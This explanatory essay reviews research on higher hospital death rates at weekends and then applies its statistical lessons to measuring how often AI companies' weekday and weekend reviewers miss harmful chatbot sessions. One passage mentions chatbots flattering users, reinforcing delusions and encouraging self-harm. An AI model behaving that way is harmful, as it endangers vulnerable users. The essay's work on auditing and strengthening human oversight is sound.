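An organisation that can count harms can compare well-staffed periods with thinly staffed ones. Hospitals have done this on a very large scale. They usually have fewer senior doctors on duty at weekends, and patients admitted at a weekend are more likely to die than those admitted on a weekday. Researchers call this difference the weekend effect and have argued for more than twenty years about whether thin staffing or a different mix of patients causes it.

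The debate over weekend hospital deaths began in 2001, when Bell and Redelmeier examined the 100 leading causes of death in Canadian hospitals. For 23 of them, patients admitted at weekends had higher death rates than those admitted on weekdays, according to *Is hospital mortality higher at weekends?*, a commentary in The Lancet. Studies in many other countries found similar differences. The British government responded by promising full hospital services seven days a week, which makes sense only if better weekend staffing would prevent the additional deaths.

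### The size of the weekend effect

*Magnitude and modifiers of the weekend effect in hospital admissions* (Chen, Armoiry and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 68 studies covering more than 640 million admissions. In the pooled studies of deaths, the odds of dying were 16% higher for patients admitted at weekends than for those admitted on weekdays (odds ratio 1.16). The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, was 1.10 to 1.23.

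The odds of death are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive, so an odds ratio has to be converted before it gives a number of deaths. In a study of 3.1 million emergency admissions in England, *Weekend admission to hospital has a higher risk of death*, 65.3 of every 1,000 weekday patients died. With that baseline:

weekday odds = 65.3 / 934.7 = 0.0699

weekend odds = 0.0699 × 1.16 = 0.0810

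weekend deaths per 1,000 = 1,000 × 0.0810 / 1.0810 = 75

That is about 10 more deaths per 1,000 admissions. But the pooled ratio includes planned admissions, for which the ratio was 1.70. For emergencies alone, the ratio was 1.11, which gives 72 deaths per 1,000, about 7 more than on weekdays. If poor care caused those extra deaths, it would kill about 70 people a year at a hospital that admitted 200 emergency patients every weekend.

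The results also varied a lot between studies. Chen and colleagues estimate that a new study would probably find an odds ratio between 1.00 and 1.34. Small studies tended to report larger effects, perhaps because journals are more likely to publish striking results, and correcting for this lowered the pooled odds ratio from 1.16 to 1.11.

### Sicker patients

If weekend patients are sicker when they arrive, more of them will die even with the same care. Most studies use administrative records, which list a patient's age, diagnosis and other illnesses but not how ill the patient was on arrival, so two patients with pneumonia can look identical even when one is close to death.

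In *Mortality risks associated with emergency admissions during weekends and public holidays*, Walker, Mason and colleagues (2017) studied 503,938 emergency admissions to four Oxford hospitals from 2006 to 2014. They included the results of 15 routine blood tests in their analysis. Within 30 days, 4.7% of patients admitted on weekdays and 5.1% of those admitted at weekends had died.

About 54% of the admissions had results for all 15 tests. Among these, the risk of death estimated from administrative records alone was 11% higher for Saturday and Sunday admissions than for Wednesday ones. Adjusting for the blood tests reduced the excess to 7% for Saturday and 5% for Sunday. The tests therefore explained about a third of the Saturday excess (95% confidence interval 21% to 70%) and about half of the Sunday excess (at least 34%).

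The tests explained 87% of the excess deaths on public holidays, with a lower bound of 45%. This counts against staffing as the main cause, because hospitals staff public holidays much as they staff weekends. If thin staffing were causing the deaths, a similar excess should have remained on both after accounting for the tests.

Most of the remaining weekend excess came from patients who arrived between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., whose risk was 18% higher than that of weekday patients who arrived at the same hours. Senior doctors and scans are hard to get throughout the weekend, so a shortage of them doesn't easily explain an excess around midday. Walker and colleagues suggest that some people may put off going to hospital on Friday or Saturday night, and that frail people may have nowhere else to go when other services are closed.

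The Oxford researchers had no staffing records, so they tested the effect of staffing indirectly. Hospitals fix their rotas in advance, so on an unusually busy Tuesday the same staff care for more patients. Patients who arrived on unusually busy days were no more likely to die. Needleman and colleagues, by contrast, found that shifts with many admissions and discharges were more dangerous. They measured individual wards, while the Oxford study measured whole hospitals, where a quiet ward can offset an overloaded one.

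### Fewer mild cases

A hospital's death rate can also rise at weekends because it admits fewer patients who are likely to survive. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 emergency patients on a weekday. 20% of the 200 who are severely ill die, as do 2% of the 800 who are mildly ill. The total is 56 deaths, a rate of 5.6%.

On Saturday the same mix of people falls ill, but 300 of the mild cases are not admitted. The hospital admits the other 700, of whom 50 die, so the death rate among admitted patients rises to 7.1%. If hospital care would not have helped the 300, 6 of them die elsewhere and total deaths are still 56. The odds ratio for death after weekend admission is about 1.3, even though the weekend caused no extra deaths.

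*Higher mortality rates amongst emergency patients admitted to hospital at weekends* (Meacock, Anselmi and colleagues, 2016) examined whether this happens in practice. The researchers counted everyone who attended an accident and emergency (A&E) department over 11 months at England's 140 general hospital trusts, each of which runs one or more public hospitals. They also examined patients whom family doctors and clinics sent straight to a ward.

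| Patients | Number per weekday | Number per weekend day | Weekday death rate | Weekend death rate | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who attended A&E | 37,812 | 38,254 | 1.03% | 0.99% | 1.01 |
| Those whom A&E admitted | 11,360 | 10,526 | 3.42% | 3.59% | 1.05 |
| Those admitted directly | 3,404 | 1,317 | 2.37% | 2.72% | 1.21 |

Patients admitted from A&E at weekends had 5.4% higher odds of death than those admitted on weekdays, but among everyone who attended A&E, the odds were only 1.0% higher at weekends. Doctors admitted a smaller share of attenders at weekends (27.5% against 30.0%).

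The weekend excess in the death rate was largest for direct admissions. These fell by 61% at weekends, when many family doctors and clinics are closed, while deaths among these patients fell proportionally less, from 81 a day to 36. There is no wider group of patients to count here, because the weekend figures leave out people who would have seen a doctor on Saturday but waited until Monday.

In the University of Manchester's *National study casts doubt on higher weekend death rate*, Meacock called the weekend effect "a statistical artefact" and said that extending services would not reduce deaths. The data don't support so firm a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for all A&E attenders runs from 0.997 to 1.022, and the upper limit corresponds to about 8 extra deaths on each weekend day across England, or roughly 850 a year. The study also counted only deaths in hospital, so it would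 have missed a patient who died at home after being sent home from A&E on Sunday.

Staffing is a less likely explanation because the odds of death were also higher for people who attended A&E on Monday, when hospitals are back to normal staffing. Compared with people who attended on Wednesday, the odds were 3.7% higher for those who attended on Sunday and 3.4% higher for those who attended on Monday. Both differences were statistically significant.

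Staffing can affect which patients a hospital admits. Hospital Healthcare reports a study in which junior doctors in an emergency department admitted less-sick patients at half the weekday rate at weekends. Senior doctors admitted patients in the same pattern all week, and their patients showed no weekend effect. If the juniors were right to send those patients home, the weekend death rate among admitted patients rose without any extra deaths. If they sent home people who needed treatment, a study of admitted patients would miss some of the harm.

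### Errors in the records

Some weekday patients in these studies did not have the illness that their records listed. Li and Rothwell (2016), in *Biases in detection of apparent “weekend effect” on outcome*, checked hospital codes against a research project that tried to find every stroke among 92,728 people in Oxfordshire. Between 2002 and 2014, hospitals recorded 1,693 acute stroke admissions among these people, of which only 1,055 were correct.

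False cases made up 41.0% of recorded strokes on weekdays and 26.5% at weekends. Many were people who had survived an earlier stroke and come back for a planned test or procedure. Hospitals do most of that work on weekdays, and few of these patients die, so including them lowered the recorded weekday death rate for stroke.

| Admissions counted | Weekday patients who died within 30 days | Weekend patients who died within 30 days |
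|---|---|---|
| All those recorded as acute stroke | 17.5% | About 18% |
| Only those recorded correctly | 22.9% | About 20% |

The weekend figures here are calculated from the study's totals. Removing the errors turned a small weekend disadvantage into a small advantage. When Li and Rothwell included the strokes that hospital codes had missed, and adjusted for severity, age and earlier disability, the odds ratio for death after weekend admission was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.15).

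No sign of a harmful weekend effect remained for these stroke patients. But the interval includes the 1.11 that Chen and colleagues found for emergencies in general, so the study can't rule out an effect of that size. Stroke may also be unusually easy to miscode, because patients often return to hospital with the same diagnosis. Excluding planned admissions would not have removed all the false cases, since some were recorded as emergencies.

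The reductions from the three explanations can't be added together. A hospital that turns away mild cases admits sicker patients on average, so the blood tests in Oxford and the count of A&E attenders partly measure the same thing.

### Specialist hours and deaths

The studies of case mix test staffing only indirectly. The High-intensity Specialist-Led Acute Care (HiSLAC) project set out to measure it by surveying English trusts on how much care emergency patients received from specialists, meaning fully trained senior doctors, on a Sunday and on a Wednesday. Aldridge and colleagues published the first results in 2016, and *The ‘weekend effect’ in acute medicine* (Tarrant, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) summarises them. In the median trust, the intensity of specialist care on Sunday was 48% of its Wednesday level.

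The researchers found no significant association between how much a trust cut specialist cover on Sundays and the size of its weekend effect. If the missing specialists caused the extra deaths, the trusts with the biggest cuts should have had the largest effects.

This is the most direct evidence against the government's explanation, but the test may not have been very sensitive. A trust that admits 5,000 emergency patients at weekends in a year might expect about 360 of them to die. Chance could move that number by about 10% either way, which is as large as the average weekend effect for emergencies. Comparing many trusts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Trusts with sicker weekend patients may also have arranged more specialist cover, which would hide any benefit of that cover.

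The survey also measured only specialist staffing, and the Pennsylvania trial suggests that adding a specialist may change little where other cover is good. So we can learn little from the result about weekends with too few nurses, a shortage that the ward studies linked to deaths.

An American study had more staffing data but less detail about time. Ricciardi, Nelson and colleagues (2014) examined 26 million unplanned hospital stays in *Is the presence of medical trainees associated with increased mortality*. Hospitals with more nurses or doctors per bed had about 10% lower odds of death. The study found no interaction between staffing and the day of admission. Better-staffed hospitals had fewer deaths all week, and their weekend effect was no smaller. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that low staffing significantly affects deaths at weekends.

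The staffing figures came from an annual survey of hospitals rather than from rosters, so this study would not detect a hospital that had many nurses per bed over the year but was short of them every Sunday.

The same study found that the odds of death were higher in hospitals with the most trainee doctors than in hospitals with none, by 5% for patients who arrived on weekdays and by 17% for those who arrived at weekends. The gap may be larger at weekends because trainees have less supervision then. But hospitals with many trainees also tend to receive the most difficult cases, and the administrative records may not capture how ill those patients were.

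Reading patients' records and watching staff at work can show more about care than counting deaths. HiSLAC's second phase used both methods in 20 hospitals, ten with relatively high specialist cover at weekends and ten with low cover. The observers did not know which hospitals had more specialists, so expectations about staffing could not bias their observations.

Chen and colleagues reviewed earlier studies as part of HiSLAC and found little evidence that weekend care was worse. Some of the studies found more complications after weekend admission, but none of those adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival. In one study, staff recorded vital signs more reliably at weekends than on weekdays.

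### Where a gap remains

Some weekend effects remain after adjustment. In *The Weekend Effect on In-Hospital Mortality*, Hrubá, Žigová and colleagues (2025) studied 45,955 stays in a large internal medicine department in Bratislava, Slovakia, from 2010 to 2022. Of the patients who arrived at weekends, 15.58% died, compared with 10.47% of those who arrived on weekdays. The odds ratio was 1.58 before adjustment and 1.31 afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.41).

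An odds ratio of 1.31 corresponds to about 28 extra deaths per 1,000 patients at that department's weekday death rate. The adjustment covered age, sex, length of stay and readmission, but not how ill patients were when they arrived. The department takes planned admissions from the whole country, and it admitted only half as many patients per day at weekends. On an average weekend day, it admitted about a quarter fewer patients who later died than on an average weekday. In England, the same pattern came from a change in the mix of patients admitted.

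The gap in Bratislava widened during the pandemic, reaching 8 percentage points in 2021. Possible explanations include overstretched staff, fewer planned admissions, and people with Covid waiting until they were very ill to go to hospital. The study can't separate these causes.

Results from other places also conflict. *Weekend effect on mortality by medical specialty in six secondary hospitals* found a weekend effect among emergency internal medicine patients in the Helsinki area. *Reduced 30-day in-hospital but increased long-term mortality* found that weekend patients at a Dublin hospital were less likely to die in hospital within 30 days but more likely to die in the long term, so looking only at the first month would have made weekends look safer.

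The weekend effect also varies by illness. Chen and colleagues report that studies consistently found it for swollen or burst arteries (aortic aneurysm), blood clots in the lungs and cancer, but not for chronic airway obstruction. Worse weekend care is a plausible cause for ruptured arteries, because a delayed scan or operation can kill the patient. It is a less obvious cause for cancer, where a few hours' delay rarely decides whether a patient lives. The cancer result may instead reflect people near the end of their lives going to hospital at weekends because they can't get care at home.

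*Weekend admissions and mortality for major acute disorders across England and Wales* found that the type of disease and the fall in admissions at weekends together explained more than 60% of the variation in weekend effects. For most of the conditions with the largest effects, admissions fell by more than 40%. Weekend patients were nevertheless slightly younger and had slightly fewer other recorded illnesses, which doesn't suggest that they were sicker overall. But administrative records measure severity poorly, so this is weak evidence that they were equally ill.

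The largest ratios of weekend to weekday mortality come from planned operations. *Hospital admission on weekends for patients who have surgery and 30-day mortality* (O'Leary, Wunsch and colleagues, 2019) matched 159,101 surgical patients in Ontario who were admitted at a weekend with similar patients admitted on a weekday. For urgent surgery, the odds of death within 30 days did not differ significantly between the two groups. Patients who were admitted for planned surgery and had it the same weekend had 3.3 times the odds of death of their weekday matches.

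The high ratio represents a small number of deaths. Of 6,405 weekend patients, 62 died, compared with 22 of 6,405 weekday patients, a difference of about 6 per 1,000. Planned patients who came in at the weekend but had their operation on a later weekday also had 2.7 times the odds of death. A shortage of weekend surgeons can't have affected those operations. The data fit two other explanations. Hospitals may bring some patients in early because those patients need extra preparation, or may neglect planned patients at weekends while dealing with emergencies.

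### What adjustment can hide

Chen and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence on whether weekend care is worse as "very low". That rating applies to evidence of good care as well as evidence of bad care. They also warn that researchers can adjust away part of a real effect. For example, if small hospitals provide worse weekend care, adjusting for hospital size may hide some of that harm.

Blood tests can cause a similar problem. Walker and colleagues used the result closest to admission, up to two days before or after. If a patient gets worse on a Saturday while waiting for the test, the result is a mediator, like a patient's condition when staff discover a cardiac arrest late.

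Suppose the invented hospital admits all 1,000 patients on another Saturday, and they are as ill on arrival as weekday patients. Because the hospital has too few staff, 100 of the 800 mild cases become severe before their blood tests. As a result, 300 patients test as severe and 60 of them die, while 700 test as mild and 14 die. The shortage therefore causes 18 deaths, raising the total from 56 to 74.

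A researcher who adjusts for the test results will find no weekend effect, because on both days the death rate is 20% for patients who test as severe and 2% for those who test as mild. The same adjustment also removed the whole gap on the Saturday when 300 mild cases stayed out of hospital, and in that case the result was correct.

Neither a crude gap between weekends and weekdays nor the disappearance of that gap after adjustment is enough to prove whether thin staffing causes harm.

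The number of severe cases helps to distinguish the two Saturdays, because it stays at 200 when mild cases don't come in but rises to 300 when delays make patients worse. In Oxford, fewer patients with abnormal blood tests entered hospital at weekends than on weekdays, and the number with normal tests fell by a larger proportion. This looks much more like a change in admissions than widespread harm from delay, though the overall fall could still hide a smaller number of patients who got worse while waiting.

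The day on which patients die is also inconclusive evidence of whether weekend care is worse. Thin weekend staffing should endanger everyone on the wards, including people admitted on Thursday. But the Oxford study found that the day of admission mattered, not the current day, which is a reasonable argument against a general failure of weekend care. However, a nurse who misses a warning sign on Saturday may contribute to a death on Tuesday, which would be recorded on a well-staffed day.

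Measuring severity as soon as a patient arrives leaves less time for poor care to affect the measurement. A Danish study, *Linking the severity of illness and the weekend effect*, adjusted for patients' other illnesses and for triage score, a quick rating of urgency in the emergency department. Patients who arrived on weekend evenings still had higher mortality than those who arrived during the day on weekdays. This comparison can't separate the effect of the weekend from that of the evening, or show whether staffing was responsible. A hospital could learn more by varying its weekend staffing at random, as the Pennsylvania trial did with night specialists.

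## Comparing AI oversight across shifts and teams

Suppose an AI company finds that its weekend reviewers miss 24% of harmful sessions, while its weekday reviewers miss 14%. Fewer reviewers work at weekends, which could explain the difference. But weekend sessions may also contain harms that are harder for anyone to recognise, much as hospitals admit a different mix of patients at weekends. To separate the two explanations, the company needs to know how its cases differ between weekdays and weekends.

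### How AI use changes by hour and day

The Microsoft study *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified 37.5 million conversations that people had with the consumer version of the Copilot chatbot between January and September 2025. On desktop computers, work and careers overtook technology as the most common topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Religion and philosophy ranked higher late at night. Programming was more common than games on weekdays, but games were more common at weekends. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour.

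The Copilot report ranks topics but doesn't give their shares, so a company can't use it to estimate how much its mix of cases is likely to change. The June 2026 Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) found that personal use accounted for about 35% of conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Cowork, a related product, on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Business letters, marketing copy and slide decks made up less of weekend use, while emotional support, medical questions and investment advice made up more. Work with Anthropic's coding agent also shifted from debugging towards games and trading software.

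The mix of questions also changes with the time of day within a single topic. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 and found that questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing became more common in the evening and at night, while research and paperwork became less common. According to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, the share about emotions and wellbeing rose from 3.4% during the day to 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night.

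OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. As with the ransomware figures, this is roughly the share we would expect if conversations were spread evenly across the week, since 63% to 73% of the week lies outside those hours, depending on whether clinics open at weekends. The figure doesn't show that people ask different questions outside clinic hours.

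These studies classified topics, not harms, so they can't show that harms are harder to recognise at night. There are reasons to expect it, though, because bad emotional support from a chatbot doesn't cause a test to fail, as faulty code can. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025) notes that chatbots have told people only what they wanted to hear, reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm. A reply that agrees with a deluded user can look kind when read alone, so a reviewer may have to read the whole conversation to see the problem.

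Reviewers need medical knowledge to assess medical questions, and users don't always reveal why they are asking. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suspect that some general health questions reflect personal worries. A reviewer who reads "What causes a tight chest?" can't tell whether it came from a student or from someone having a heart attack.

### Comparing both shifts on the same mix

A company can allow for these differences by standardisation, which means working out what each shift's miss rate would be if both had the same mix of cases. Suppose auditors re-read a random sample of sessions from each shift and sort the harmful ones into easy and hard to recognise. They find:

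| | Weekday share of harms | Weekday miss rate | Weekend share of harms | Weekend miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 50% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 14% | 100% | 24% |

The overall rates are averages of the easy and hard rates, weighted by how common each kind is:

weekday rate = (0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 14%

weekend rate = (0.5 × 12%) + (0.5 × 36%) = 24%

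To standardise the weekend rate, the company keeps the weekend reviewers' miss rates but uses the weekday mix:

standardised weekend rate = (0.8 × 12%) + (0.2 × 36%) = 16.8%

The larger share of hard cases at weekends accounts for 7.2 of the 10 percentage points, and the other 2.8 remain when the mix of easy and hard cases is the same.

The 2.8-point gap depends on which mix of easy and hard harms the company uses. If it applied the weekend mix to both shifts, weekday reviewers would miss 20% of harms and weekend reviewers 24%, a gap of 4 points. The ratio is 1.2 with either mix, because weekend reviewers miss both easy and hard harms at 1.2 times the weekday rate. A company should state which mix it used and report the rates for easy and hard harms separately.

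The 2.8-point gap could also be due to chance. If the auditors found 200 harmful sessions in each shift, the gap's 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to 10 points. The company would need roughly 1,300 harmful sessions per shift to clearly distinguish a gap of that size from zero.

Hospitals often publish a different measure, the standardised mortality ratio. It divides a hospital's deaths by the number a national model predicts for its patients, then multiplies by 100. An AI company could likewise divide each team's misses by the number expected at weekday miss rates, but comparing two teams' ratios can be misleading.

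For example, two teams might each miss 20% of easy harms and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of the first team's harms are easy, it misses 22% overall against an expected 14%, a ratio of 157. If half of the second team's harms are easy, it misses 25% against an expected 20%, a ratio of 125. The first team looks worse, although both teams miss the same share of each kind of harm. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, a study of units for premature babies, describes this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups gives a misleading comparison. It found differences of more than 20% even between some units with similar proportions of high-risk babies.

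### What to adjust for

Real cases differ in more ways than easy and hard. Six factors are worth recording for every audited session:

- Type of use, such as medical questions, emotional support or coding, because the mix changes over the week.
- Severity, as judged by someone who doesn't know which shift reviewed the session.
- Language. Only about 45% of the conversations in Microsoft's health study were in English, and the languages that reach a global team change as users in different countries wake up and go to bed.
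- Model version, because different models make different mistakes. Anthropic reports that Opus, its most capable class of model in that comparison, handled 54% of sessions with its coding agent but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. A change in the mix of products can therefore change the mix of models.
- User type. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) estimates that 82% to 89% of use of Microsoft's Copilot chat for businesses is for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. A company that serves both businesses and consumers will see its mix change when offices close.
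- Flag source. A user who complains often explains what went wrong, while a filter may give only a score.

Usage can also vary with the date. Anthropic found that tax conversations were eight times as common before the US tax deadline in April 2026 as on an average day in May. So the company should compare each weekend with the weekdays next to it, not with a yearly average.

Adjusting for all six factors at once quickly becomes impractical. Four types of use, three levels of severity, five languages, two model versions, two types of user and three flag sources make 720 possible combinations. A weekend sample of 200 harmful sessions would leave at least 520 of them empty, and the company can't calculate a miss rate for an empty combination. Hospitals have the same difficulty even with far more data. *Direct risk standardisation* found that all 146 English hospitals it studied had no patients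 in some combinations.

Its solution is to group patients by their predicted risk of death instead of by every combination of factors. An AI company could use past audits to predict how likely reviewers are to miss each harmful session, divide the sessions into perhaps five bands by that likelihood, and compare the shifts within each band. The choice of method can affect the result, as two of the eight hospitals with the worst results under the older method were not among the worst 40 under the new one.

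A company could therefore try several methods of adjustment and publish only the one that makes its weekend team look best. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer care*, a systematic review, found only six studies that had recalculated death rates with different methods of adjustment, and recommended that future studies do so. Choosing the main method before seeing the results, and reporting the others beside it, would make this selection harder.

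### When adjustment makes things worse

The severity labels that reviewers already give each case are unreliable for measuring how many severe harms they miss, because a reviewer who misses a harm has no reason to label it severe. If reviewers labelled every harm they missed as mild, they would seem to have caught every severe one.

Differences in how reviewers label difficulty can also make two equally good shifts appear to differ. Suppose the weekday and weekend shifts both face a mix of 80% easy and 20% hard harms, and both miss 10% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, but hurried weekend reviewers label half of the hard harms as easy. The weekend miss rate for harms labelled easy is then 12.2%. Standardising to the weekday mix gives the weekend shift an overall miss rate of 15.8%, although the true rate for both shifts is 14%.

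This is an example of the constant risk fallacy, the mistake of assuming a factor has the same relationship to the outcome in every group. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways it can arise.

The first is that one group records the factor less accurately. In their invented example, two hospitals each admit 7,000 patients with the same illnesses, provide the same quality of care, and have 1,500 deaths. Hospital A records all of its patients' other illnesses, but hospital B leaves many out, so its patients look healthier than they are. The model predicts 1,500 deaths at hospital A and 743 at hospital B, giving standardised mortality ratios of 100 and 202. Before adjustment the hospitals look the same, as they should, but afterwards hospital B seems twice as dangerous.

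The second can happen even when everyone records the factor correctly. Emergency patients are usually very ill, but some hospitals admit many people with minor problems as emergencies. The model predicts too many deaths at those hospitals, which makes their ratios look better than they should.

Mohammed and colleagues found signs of both problems in four English hospitals. The hospital with the lowest mortality ratio recorded the most additional illnesses per patient, although its overall death rate and lengths of stay did not suggest that its patients were sicker. The share of emergency patients who went home the same day ranged from about 10% to 20%. Across the four hospitals, the death rate was 4.6% among these same-day patients and 10.7% among emergency patients who stayed longer.

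*Monitoring mortality* (Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, 2009), from the academic unit behind the mortality ratios, disputes how much this matters. It accepts that poor recording affects the ratios but argues that the size of the effect is what counts, and it calls the two-hospital example extreme and artificial. The paper is right that the example can't show how large the problem is in practice. In the real hospitals, the relationship between recorded illnesses and death differed only modestly from the model's, and the difference faded as recording improved. The discrepancy for emergency admissions was much larger and persisted in all three years.

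Mohammed and colleagues suggest testing each factor by asking whether its recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. A company can ask whether the value would change if the same session reached a different shift. Language and model version should stay the same, but reviewers' severity labels might change. Flag source passes the test only if flags take the same route all week. If support staff deal with trivial complaints on weekdays but every complaint goes straight to reviewers at weekends, "user complaint" indicates a clearer case on a Tuesday than on a Sunday.

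The company can also check whether each factor affects the miss rate similarly in both shifts. In the worked example it does, because hard harms are three times as likely as easy ones to go unrecognised on both weekdays and weekends. A difference between shifts is worth investigating, but it may be real rather than an error in the data. For example, weekend reviewers may miss far more harms in Polish because the only Polish speaker works Monday to Friday. Statistical methods cannot distinguish a real difference from a data error, so someone has to find out how each shift works.

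Even perfect records would not prove that reduced weekend oversight caused the remaining 2.8-point difference, because the weekend's hard cases may be harder than the weekday's in ways nobody recorded. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* uses the term "case-mix adjustment fallacy" for attributing any difference that remains after adjustment to quality of care. Girling, Hofer and colleagues (2012) warn against the same inference in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*.

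### When thin cover changes the cases

The harder weekend mix accounts for 7.2 points of the gap. Whether thin cover is to blame for these points depends on why the mix is harder.

If people ask more medical and emotional questions at weekends because they are off work, they would do so even if the company had a full team on duty. The weekend then affects both the number of reviewers and the difficulty of the cases, so the mix of cases is a confounder and the company should adjust for it. If other differences between the shifts don't matter, the effect of having fewer reviewers is 2.8 points.

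But some people who misuse AI may choose weekends because few reviewers are working, as ship crews on the North Sea seem to have chosen the night. In that case, low reviewer staffing causes the harder mix of cases, so the mix is a mediator and the company should not adjust for it. If evasion explained the whole change in the mix, the effect of low staffing would be the full 10 points.

Both things may happen at once, and a single set of records can't show how much of the change each one causes. The company should therefore report both gaps. Users experience the 10-point gap, so it's useful for deciding when to schedule more reviewers. The 2.8-point gap better reflects how differently the two shifts handle similar cases. Publishing only the smaller gap could hide a problem that the company's staffing had created.

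A comparison between shifts should report the number of missed harms as well as the percentage, because evasion can make harmful sessions more common as well as harder to detect. If reviewers miss 14% of 100 harmful sessions on an average weekday and 24% of 150 on an average weekend day, they miss 14 sessions on the weekday and 36 on the weekend day. The percentages alone would not show that the weekend day had 50 more harmful sessions.

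Short staffing can also lengthen the queue, give reviewers less time to read each case and tire them. These are mediators too, so the company should not adjust for them either. If it compared only cases that reviewers had read for six minutes, it would leave out the cases they had rushed.

### Designs that need less adjustment

*Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four methods of adjusting for differences between groups, and none removed the bias adequately. The bias was large enough to produce false findings of benefit or harm. A company can avoid much of this bias by changing how it compares shifts and teams.

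The most reliable way to make the cases comparable is to assign them to shifts at random. A company can sometimes do this by holding transcripts with low-urgency flags for a day, whereas a hospital can't delay treating a patient with chest pain. Apart from chance differences, random assignment balances the cases on every characteristic, including those nobody recorded. It can't measure evasion, however, because the misuse happens before the company assigns the case.

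Unplanned absences are a natural experiment because the company can compare days when reviewers are off sick with similar days when the full team is present. Researchers used a similar method when they compared each hospital ward with itself over time. Misusers are unlikely to know that a reviewer has called in sick, so the comparison excludes most attempts to exploit reduced review. Influenza could distort the results, as it could on the wards, if more users ask about symptoms while reviewers are ill. Absences also tend to be short and involve only one or two people, so they reveal little about the effects of a permanent staff cut.

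Lasting changes in oversight can show the effects of evasion because misusers have time to notice them. A company with six regional teams that plans to add weekend reviewers could add them to one team each month, in random order, and compare that team with those still waiting. If the share of hard cases falls after misusers have had time to notice, evasion probably contributed to it. If the share stays the same, users' ordinary routines are a more likely explanation. A new model released to every region at once is less likely to distort the comparison because it would affect all the teams. But misusers might move to a region that still has few weekend reviewers, which would make the added reviewers look more effective than they are.

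All of these designs need a fair way to decide which sessions were harmful. One expert panel should re-read a random sample from every shift without knowing who reviewed each session or what they decided. According to the systematic review of hospital quality, reviewers who know which hospitals have high death rates may examine those hospitals more critically, and this information is harder to hide when they read individual patients' notes. Chat transcripts have the same problem, because a user may mention that it's three in the morning, which could identify the shift. Randomly assigning sessions to shifts helps, because the time of a conversation then doesn't reveal which shift reviewed it.

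### A study one company could run

A company could combine random assignment with a blind panel. Each Friday for 20 weeks, it would set aside 200 sessions with low-urgency flags and send a random half to Friday's full shift and the rest to Saturday's smaller one. These sessions would replace others that the shifts would have read, so neither shift would get extra work. Both shifts would see only what was in the records on Friday.

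The outcome would be the share of harmful sessions that the shift did not recognise as harmful within 24 hours of receiving them. Sessions that nobody opened would count as missed, so the result would reflect both coverage and sensitivity. The panel would read all 4,000 sessions, which would take about 400 hours at six minutes each.

If 12% of the sessions were harmful, each shift would receive about 240 harmful ones, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 14% and 24%. But random assignment gives both shifts the same mix of sessions, so the gap may be closer to 2.8 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that gap would require about 2,600 harmful sessions per shift, or some 43,000 sessions in total. Reading them would occupy more than two people full-time for a year, which is feasible for a large AI company but not for a clinic. The smaller study could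 still show whether the Saturday shift was missing far more harms.

Both versions would need more sessions if a few reviewers accounted for most of the misses. The result would also reflect everything else that differs about Saturday, including who works then and whether a manager is available. To isolate the effect of the number of reviewers, the company would have to vary that number at random from one Saturday to the next.

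The main threat to this comparison is error in the panel's own judgement. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, question whether experts can reliably identify individual deaths as avoidable, and judging whether a chatbot's advice was harmful may be just as difficult. If the panel wrongly labelled 2% of harmless sessions as harmful, it would add about 35 false cases to the 240 real ones in each shift, and reviewers who correctly passed those sessions would seem to have missed harm. The measured miss rates would rise from 14% to 25% on Friday and from 24% to 34% on Saturday, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to about 9. Checking every session labelled harmful a second time, as in a random audit, would remove most of these errors and take perhaps 60 more hours of reading.
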